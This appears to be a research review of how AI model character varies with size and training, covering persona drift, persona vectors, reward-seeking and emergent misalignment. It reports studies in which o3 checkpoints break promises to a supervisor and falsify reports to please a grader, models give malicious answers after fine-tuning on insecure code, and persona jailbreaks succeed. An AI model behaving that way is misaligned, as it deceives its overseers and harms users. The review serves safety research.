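The denominator in the last column is the number of questions that the model answered correctly in at least one setting. Larger models were steadier overall, but the trend is uneven. From 7 to 14 billion parameters, the difference in accuracy between settings grew slightly, and so did a measure of how much the ranking of the personas changed.

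These results are weak evidence about character because steadiness here depends heavily on what the model knows. A model that knows the answer will usually give it in every setting, while one that has to guess will get different questions right in each setting, whatever its persona.

### Drift in long conversations

In an early study of long conversations, larger models changed more. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had two copies of the same model discuss 36 personal topics, such as friendship, regret and death, taken from a psychology experiment on creating closeness between people. After 12, 24 and 36 topics, they gave the model 14 questionnaires, which produce 40 scores, and counted a score as steady if it showed no statistically significant change.

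| Model | All steady scores (of 40) | Personality (of 12) | Relationships and interests (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 4 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 | 7 | 16 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 16 | 11 | 3 |

The researchers attribute the trend to the content of the models' answers. The larger models invented memories, regrets and relationships, which stayed in the conversation as apparent facts about the speaker. The smaller ones looked steady partly because they had hardly taken on a character. They often declined to answer on the grounds that they were AI systems, or explained the topic in general terms.

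The separate counts weaken the case for a general loss of identity. In all three families, the smallest model and the next larger one had the same number of steady personality scores. Almost all of the decline was in the scores for relationships and interests, six of which measure how the model sees its conversation partner. It may be appropriate for those six to change after dozens of intimate exchanges.

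The method also counts changes without measuring their size. A small change is easier to detect when a model's answers vary little at random. If larger models answer questionnaires more consistently, as Tosato and colleagues found, they could show more statistically significant changes without drifting further.

Assigning a persona helped the 405-billion-parameter Llama model more than GPT-4o. Llama had 7 steady scores without a persona, 16 with an outgoing, goal-oriented one, and 10 with an emotionally sensitive one. GPT-4o had 5 without a persona, 2 with the outgoing one, and 6 with the sensitive one.

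### Steady self-reports, fading behavior

Two studies from 2026 compare a model's description of its character with an observer's rating. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to play people with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of ADHD. Each model then talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns and filled in a symptom questionnaire, scored from 0 to 36, after turns 6, 12 and 18. Three of the models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) also rated all the transcripts, including their own, using the observer's version of the questionnaire.

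The models kept describing themselves as the same character but behaved less and less like it. With strong symptoms, the average self-report went from 28.2 to 28.4, while the observers' rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0. With moderate symptoms, the self-report stayed at 16.8 and the observers' rating fell from 13.2 to 10.8.

A model can easily give steady self-reports because the persona instruction is still in the prompt when it fills in the questionnaire. These self-reports can also differ greatly from the model's behavior. Without a persona, the models rated themselves at about 15 points, while the observers gave them fewer than 2.

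The fall in the observers' ratings has several possible causes. The conversation may have moved to topics where the symptoms were less relevant, and a neutral partner did little to prompt them. The observers may also judge a long transcript differently from a short one. Their agreement with each other fell from 0.83 to 0.69 over the conversation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The amount of fading varied between models, with no clear relation to size. For strong symptoms, the rating fell by 4.8 points in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, and by 4.4 in GPT OSS, which has 120 billion. It fell by 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 5.5 in GPT 5.1, but neither model's size is public.

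*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to five published patient cases. Over nine exchanges, self-reported severity rose slightly in four of the five models, by 0.08 to 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The observers' ratings fell for GPT 5.4 and GPT OSS but rose for Gemini and DeepSeek, so fading is not a general rule.

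The same study shows that a model can steadily play a stereotype instead of the character it was given. Each model filled in the questionnaire in up to 50 separate conversations per condition, and in 30 percent of the combinations of question and condition it gave exactly the same answer every time. Yet all six models tested this way exaggerated the illness. The mildest patient's real score was 2.64, but the models gave scores between 4.08 and 5.37. They varied their answers about dieting from case to case, but rated dissatisfaction with the body near the maximum for every patient.

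A conversation partner can also change how a model behaves. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) first had each model debate a copy of itself for 20 turns and recorded where its writing ended up in a numerical map of meaning and style. They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved toward its partner's usual end point, where 0 means it did not move toward that point and 1 means it reached it.

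Claude 4.5 Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Both are among their developers' smaller models, so a small model can apparently be quite resistant. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano is less certain because it comes from a single pairing, with GPT-4o mini.

### The Assistant Axis

Questionnaires and observers measure character from the outside. Lu and colleagues, whose study includes the conversation about suicidal thoughts, also followed it in the activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, from 240 questions and five versions of the role instruction. As with persona vectors, a judge model removed the answers that did not express the role, and the researchers took a difference of averages. The result is the Assistant Axis:

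axis = (mean activation as the assistant) − (mean activation over all fully played roles)

The projection of an activation onto this axis shows how closely the model resembles its usual character at that moment. Characters like consultants and reviewers are near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards are near the other. When steered away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be someone else. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

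To study drift, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They were furthest from it after messages that asked them to reflect on their own workings, describe their experiences or write in a particular voice, and after messages that revealed emotional vulnerability.

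This drift is mostly a response to the latest message. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. A model may therefore return to its usual character when the user asks a practical question, but in a long emotional conversation each new message can keep it from returning.

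Drift makes harmful answers more likely but does not always produce them. The researchers gave models a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The models' position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second, at 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant.

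To limit drift, the researchers introduced activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis:

h becomes h − min(h · v − τ, 0) × v

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h · v is the projection, and τ is the minimum allowed projection. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 4, the bracket gives −6, so the formula adds 6 units of v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, the bracket gives 0 and nothing changes. Capping therefore changes the activation only when the projection is below τ, unlike an ordinary steering vector, which is added at every token.

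The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in a large sample of assistant and role-playing answers, which was close to the assistant's average. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, in this case prompts that assign the model a harmful persona to get around its safety training. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

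Many jailbreaks still worked with capping. Without it, they succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models, so a 60 percent reduction would leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35 percent. The researchers also chose the best of many settings on these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

The study's three models come from three families, so it can't isolate the effect of size. It does show that a model with 70 billion parameters can drift in the same kinds of conversation as one with 27 billion. The researchers conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant character.

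### Do the choices fit together?

A model can also be steady in what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's choices between outcomes fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model always chooses the outcome with the higher number. No utility function fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper reports that choices become more coherent as models become more capable.

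Better training can make a model more capable without making it larger, so capability is not the same as parameter count. More capable models may contradict themselves less often because they understand the options better and make fewer mistakes, rather than because they have stronger values.

A model's choices could be coherent within each situation but differ from one situation to the next. In the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the "blissful" or "hostile" vector considerably changed how the model ranked activities.

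*Stick to your Role!* (2024) tested how steadily models keep a character by having them play a set of characters in conversations on different topics. It then checked whether the characters who cared most about a value in one conversation still cared most about it when the topic changed. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were steadier than Llama 2 and Phi, but all of them were less steady than people.

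### Reliable or hard to change?

A model with a steady character is easier to rely on because a few tests can predict its behavior in many situations. The improvement on questionnaires helps with this only if the answers match what the model does. The ADHD study found that the two can differ, so a developer who tests a large model only by questionnaire could miss a change in its behavior.

A model that keeps a character steadily also keeps any faults in it. The simulated patients with eating disorders remained too ill even when the prompt described a mild case in detail. In a deployed assistant, an equally steady habit of flattery could persist despite instructions to stop.

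However, a model's personality can stay stable under irrelevant changes and still be easy to change on request. Serapio-García and colleagues also instructed models to show a trait at nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Only the relatively large models, which also had the more coherent personality scores, showed a clear difference between the lowest level and the highest.

It is unknown whether the same is true of steering vectors, because none of these studies measured both steadiness and potency in models of several sizes. A steadier model might need a stronger edit if later layers pull its activations back toward its usual character, but it might not if it is steady only because it interprets its instructions more accurately. Activation capping avoids part of the conflict, since the developer chooses the minimum and can lower or remove it when the model should play another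 role.

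## When in training do character traits take shape inside a model?

Instruction tuning made Llama 2's answers to personality tests much more consistent, while making the base model ten times as large had no effect. Researchers can study training separately from size by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. In the two models traced so far, usable vectors for some character traits exist very early in pretraining. Later stages mostly change how readily the model expresses a trait.

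### From a description to a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method behind most of this work in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their pipeline automatically extracts a vector for a trait from a plain-language description, which it uses to generate opposing instructions, test questions and a scoring rubric. Researchers can steer a model with the vector or project activations onto it, for example to check whether further training is changing the model's character.

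The original method relies on instructions, which base models are not trained to follow. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore describe a character called Alex as cruel or kind, begin a sentence about him finding a neighbor's wallet, and let the model continue it.

### The first 0.22 percent of pretraining

They applied this to 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, mostly early ones, spanning 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of text. The four traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. They extracted a vector from each checkpoint and used it to steer that same checkpoint.

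The vectors began to work within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model could not write the coherent text expressing the traits that is needed to extract a vector, so the traits may have formed even earlier.

After 21 billion tokens of training, the model still wrote poorly, but steering already changed its text considerably. The model was asked to continue a sentence about Alex dealing with business competitors. Without steering, it wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With the "evil" vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. The judge gave this answer 89.5 out of 100 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

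The traits developed at different rates. The "evil" vector reached nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" vector had little effect even at the end of pretraining. The researchers think this is because malice is common and simple in online text, whereas humor takes more skill. But they also steered humor at 30 percent of the normal activation length and the other traits at 50 percent, which probably explains part of the difference.

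Any large edit might make a half-trained model write strange text that a judge mistakes for a trait. To rule this out, the researchers tested two kinds of control vector at five checkpoints. One pointed in a random direction. For the other, they took the answers that had produced the real vector, randomly swapped the labels "with the trait" and "without it", and recomputed the difference. The real vectors changed the trait scores 3 to 10 times as much as the controls. In most cases the controls made the text less sycophantic, while the real vector raised sycophancy by up to 42.5 points.

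### How the vectors change after that

The early vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vectors from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. The similarity then rises steadily, with the largest changes early on. The content of the traits also changes as pretraining continues. Sadism becomes more common in the "evil" answers, and the sycophantic answers less often avoid a problem by being indirect.

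Vectors from very early checkpoints still steer the finished assistant toward the same traits, though later vectors generally have more effect. This suggests that training refines an existing direction instead of replacing it.

However, more than one direction can steer the same trait. The researchers also extracted "evil" vectors from dialogues and from short stories. The three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5, yet each could steer the other kinds of text. In dialogues, the story vector raised the evil score by 25.5 points, and the dialogue vector raised it by 18.8. Two studies of "the evil vector" in models of different sizes could therefore be measuring different versions of the trait if their prompts differ.

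The main results also held in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest public checkpoint, at 1.4 percent of pretraining, already had working vectors. But "evil" vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

### What post-training does to the same vectors

OLMo-3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the effect of steering only for impoliteness, probably because its example answers are polite. Preference training reduced the effect for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly further.

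A smaller edit can't explain the drop for evil, since the researchers steered the final assistant slightly harder than the base model (55 percent of activation length instead of 50). The test format may explain part of the drop, because the base model continued sentences about Alex, while the assistant answered in its own chat format, where it has been trained to behave well.

These results resemble those for emotion vectors, where tuning changed how active the vectors were more than how they were arranged. In both cases, post-training seems to work largely with representations formed during pretraining.

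### Default, steerable and resistant traits

Four traits are too few to show what post-training does to a model's character as a whole. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two finished assistants, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at multipliers up to 2.5. The researchers sorted the traits into three groups:

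- A default trait (they call it "natural") scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points from it.
- A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points.
- A resistant trait ("intractable") starts below 70 and gains no more than 10, or the model won't produce the examples needed to extract a vector.

| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: default | Steerable | Resistant | gpt-oss-20b: default | Steerable | Resistant |
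|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, such as empathy | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General, such as sarcasm | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Schoolteacher, such as patience | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Task-performing agent, such as resourcefulness | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 28 | 1 | 29 | 18 | 6 |

Most of the defaults are traits a developer would want in an assistant. A psychologist who had not seen the results rated 7 of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, including all six clinician defaults. Steering had the most effect on traits that post-training discourages or leaves out, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

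A default trait may still be steerable. A trait that scores 95 out of 100 without steering can gain only 5 points, so it counts as a default no matter how strong its vector is. The researchers did not systematically test subtracting the vectors, which would have shown whether steering can weaken the defaults.

They found signs that default traits stay stable when a second trait is steered at the same time. They steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits ended more than 20 points below the level each reached when steered alone. All 40 came from the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. In the 48 pairs with one default and one steerable trait, at most one of the two fell that far.

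### Recovering a trait that resists

The researchers could not extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the examples when instructed to be evil. They instead extracted one from a version of the model fine-tuned to be less cautious and added it to the original. The average evil score reached 61.6 out of 100, but scores varied widely (standard deviation 44) because the model still refused some requests. In those cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content, then refused.

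The safety training had therefore prevented the usual method from finding the direction, but the model still responded to it. This fits the OLMo-3 results, although Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors, so they can't say how much of the effect was specific to this direction. Developers who fail to extract a direction for a trait thus have poor evidence that the trait is absent.

### Reinforcement learning and the grader

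Reinforcement learning, in which a grader (usually an automated program) scores the model's outputs, had little effect on the four traits in OLMo-3. But it can strengthen another trait called reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model expects the grader to reward. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intended.

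Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated what the grader prefers from what users prefer by changing the model's beliefs about each. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behave, so the models had no behavior to imitate. The researchers used documents instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt, or recognize it as a test.

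They then measured how often each copy used a given style and calculated

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit keeps the measure from flattening out when a rate is already close to 0 or 100 percent.

As a check, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which party each version was trained to please, but on three of four tests it showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly toward the grader. The researchers think that version's training was too weak to overcome the original model's existing preference for the grader.

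The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the released model. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three rivals: users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. The rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of these rivals against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

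The most striking result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
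| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the rise, including longer reasoning and better recall of the documents at later checkpoints, and concluded that none adequately accounts for it. Better recall would enlarge any preference for the grader that the model already had, and it would leave the other gaps small if the model had no strong preference between those parties.

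These are measurements of behavior, but there is also evidence from inside a model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks with easily exploited graders differently from other tasks, and that this difference grows during training. Steering against its representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward. This internal state gets stronger during training, while the parameter count presumably stays the same.

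The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. One possible reason is that Olmo 3 had already gone through preference training, while the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training. The runs may also have differed in length and task variety.

### Why would reward-seeking spread?

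Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that training on more varied tasks, with the same amount of compute, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

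An invented example shows why this could happen. Suppose a model completes 10,000 training tasks, divided equally among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward in at most 1,000 tasks, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn one in all 10,000. If the same number of tasks is divided among 1,000 environments, the trick can earn a reward in at most 10, so the general habit now has 1,000 times as many opportunities as the trick, up from 10 times. The habit has this advantage only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Physics of RL*.

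*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, presents a toy model of the same idea. In this model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

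Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which traits that are already common before reinforcement learning gain the most from it. So two models could go through the same reinforcement learning and end up with different characters because their earlier training differed.

None of these explanations depends directly on parameter count. Size could still matter indirectly, since Højmark and colleagues expect that models with a better understanding of their own situation will discover reward-seeking more easily.

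Reinforcement learning can also reward good traits. OpenAI reports substantial improvement from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking on traits such as acknowledging uncertainty and staying open to correction. But a reward-seeking model would also do well on such a test if it believed a grader was checking for these traits.

### How much of the effect of size could be training?

For traits that developers deliberately train, training after pretraining could explain most of the reported differences between small and large assistants. Training changed the honesty gap in o3 checkpoints from 16 to 78 percentage points while the model's size stayed the same. In another experiment by Højmark and colleagues, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 points. The effect of steering refusal was only about 12 points smaller in the 13-billion-parameter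 Llama 2 chat model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. These measures are not equivalent, but a modest difference in safety training could plausibly account for those 12 points.

Such a difference can look like an effect of size, as it does in Zeng's two models. The 8-billion-parameter model has 28 steerable traits and the 20-billion one has 18, but the larger model also has five more default traits and five more resistant ones. One would expect this pattern if the larger model's post-training had pushed harder both for and against particular traits, although the drop in steerable traits alone seems to support the view that larger models are harder to steer. The use of raw multipliers makes the comparison even less certain. Zeng and colleagues treat the contrast as exploratory because family, size and post-training all differ.

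Differences in training explain less of the variation between base models. Concepts became more readable with size even in the Pythia models, which share the same training text. The amount of pretraining text probably doesn't decide whether a model has a usable vector for a common trait such as evil, because that vector forms so early. It could matter more for a trait whose vector forms slowly, such as humor. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether larger models form these vectors sooner or end up with more potent ones.

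## Does narrow fine-tuning change the character of larger models more?

Post-training weakens the effect of vectors for traits such as evil, but further training on a small set of bad examples can bring these traits back. The study with the widest range of model sizes found this mostly in models with about 200 billion parameters or more. In smaller models, training data and model family seem to matter more than size.

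### From insecure code to malicious answers

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

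The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. The change therefore seems to depend on the apparent intention behind the insecure code as well as the code itself.

### The persona account

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder to find latents that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, then steered the model with the 1,000 whose activity rose most. The latent that controlled misalignment most strongly is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

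Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so making that character more active helps the model match its new training examples. But the character also behaves badly in other ways, and the model picks up those behaviors.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering with the best single feature produced misaligned answers 16 percent of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, 25 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, 35 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 62 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on bad advice had produced misaligned answers only 35 percent of the time. Steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

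These figures measure range, because the researchers allowed at most 10 percent of the answers to be incoherent. The largest model had the widest range, but Gemma 2 9B had about twice the range of Qwen2.5 7B, which is nearly the same size.

Steering could also reverse the effect of fine-tuning. Subtracting one feature lowered misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1 percent, and strengthening a safety feature in Qwen lowered it from 20.7 to 2.5 percent. The features that caused the most misalignment weren't always the best ones for removing it.

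Nadaf tested whether misalignment can develop without these directions. He extracted persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning, then removed them from the activations throughout training. Misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data, so this isn't yet a practical way to fine-tune safely.

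Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Closer prompts drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score. Models that were simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the format but not the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, made the fine-tuning about half as effective on average.

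The two accounts are partly compatible, because fine-tuning could make a persona feature more active mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. But if Li and colleagues are right about distance and format, the result of comparing model sizes may depend on the training data or test questions.

### Thirteen models from 4 to 671 billion parameters

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared GPT-4o with 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed for nearly all the open models. Each copy then wrote three completions for each of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned.

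severity = (average score after secure code) − (average score after insecure code)

Taking the difference removes the damage that any fine-tuning on code might do. The table gives the average over the available runs.

| Model | Parameters | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct | 4B | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 8B | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | −0.97 |
| Qwen3 base | 30B | 0.67 |
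| Qwen3 Instruct | 30B | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 70B | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70B | −0.02 |
| GPT-OSS | 120B | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | about 200B (outside estimate) | 2.38 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 235B | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 671B | 1.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.74 |

Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity (p = 0.012). Only two of the open models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, showed a significant effect with both seeds. GPT-OSS 20B instead scored better after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, but the difference was not significant in either run.

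### Does the correlation depend on the largest models?

Larger models tended to change more, but this trend depends mostly on the four models with 200 billion parameters or more. The correlation across all 13 models, calculated from the averages in the table, is about 0.79, somewhat higher than the published figure. Without those four, it falls to about 0.32, which could easily be chance with only nine models (p ≈ 0.4). Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge this dependence and suggest there may be a threshold instead of a steady rise. The largest open models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the researchers counted all of them. Counting only the active ones could give a different trend.

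Mixing model families doesn't explain the whole trend. Severity rises with size among the Qwen3 Instruct models (from 0.00 to 0.27 to 1.12) and between the two Llama 3.1 base models (from 0.07 to 1.53). It doesn't rise between the two Llama Instruct models, but those come from different releases.

But models of the same size can differ just as much. The two DeepSeek models differ by 1.9 points and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models by 1.5, while the smallest and largest Qwen3 Instruct models differ by 1.1. Post-training doesn't have a consistent effect either. The DeepSeek base model was less affected than the assistant, but the Llama base model was more affected.

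A second experiment, which trained models on reckless medical advice, gives stronger support for an effect of size. The correlation with size was 0.90 across 12 models. All 12 became misaligned, so any threshold near 200 billion parameters can't apply to every kind of data. However, many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data, so the scores may partly show that larger models learned the bad advice better. The same few very large models also still strongly influence the result.

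### Comparisons among smaller models

Schreiber and Goldstein also discuss two earlier studies with conflicting results. In *The Devil in the Details*, Dickson (2025) tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found a correlation of −0.63, which they interpret as less misalignment in larger models. The correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect.

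*Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025) found the opposite within one model family. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 9 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the larger model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, so changing the data made as much difference as changing the size.

The gap between these two Qwen3 models did not appear in a broader test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy. They measured each increase as a share of the room available:

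shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, an increase from 20 to 40 percent gives a shift of 0.25, because it covers a quarter of the remaining 80 points. The average shift was 0.236 in Qwen3 8B and 0.197 in Qwen3 32B. In Gemma 3 it was 0.217 at 4 billion parameters and 0.220 at 12 billion. A Ministral model with 14 billion parameters had the highest shift, 0.565, compared with 0.306 for a Llama model with 70 billion.

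These results also have weaknesses. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, and they left out incoherent answers, which became much more common in Qwen3 8B than in Qwen3 32B. They tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, so their results don't rule out a stronger effect in very large models.

There is stronger evidence that size matters for other kinds of training. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained models to reproduce their own responses to harmful requests, as if each request had come with a harmless cue such as "Excellent". In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose from 31 to as much as 97 percent. Across six Qwen3 sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the change was greater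 in larger models, but the smaller models complied more often to begin with, which left them less room to get worse.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models on average learn harmful behavior from partly poisoned data faster than smaller ones, though Gemma 2 appeared to show the reverse. The experiment measured how quickly models learn the harmful behavior in the data, and a model could learn it quickly without becoming misaligned on other subjects.

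### Does stopping early remove the effect?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints over about 40 training steps and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. For each affected run, they looked for the last checkpoint with no statistically significant difference between the insecure and secure versions. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, this was step 8, when the model had already learned 93 percent of the task.

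On average, the affected runs had learned 93 percent of the task by that point, and five of the seven had learned at least 90 percent. OpenAI doesn't provide such checkpoints for GPT-4o, so the researchers trained it at 3 percent of the default learning rate instead. The lower rate reduced misalignment by 76.5 percent and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

A checkpoint without a significant difference may still be somewhat misaligned, so the researchers also tested the early-stopped models with system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, closer to the version trained on secure code (36 percent) than to the fully trained one (74 percent). With several such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3 235B gave them 43 to 48 percent of the time, close to its fully trained version at 52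 to 53 percent. Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek, but in Qwen it seems only to have kept the change from showing without such prompts.

Early stopping also failed to prevent misalignment in models fine-tuned on medical advice. Misalignment appeared on average 39 percent of the way through training, and no model learned at least 90 percent of the task without becoming misaligned.

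Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a possible reason. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one topic and tested them on others. The two rates followed approximately the same line across models and training settings:

Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate on another topic) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate on the trained topic)

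Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 16, 50 and 84 percent become about −1, 0 and 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behavior spreads. Shorter training mostly moves a model back along the line, reducing the spread because the model learns less of the trained behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found no learning schedule that gave a 32-billion-parameter model clearly better behavior at the same training loss.

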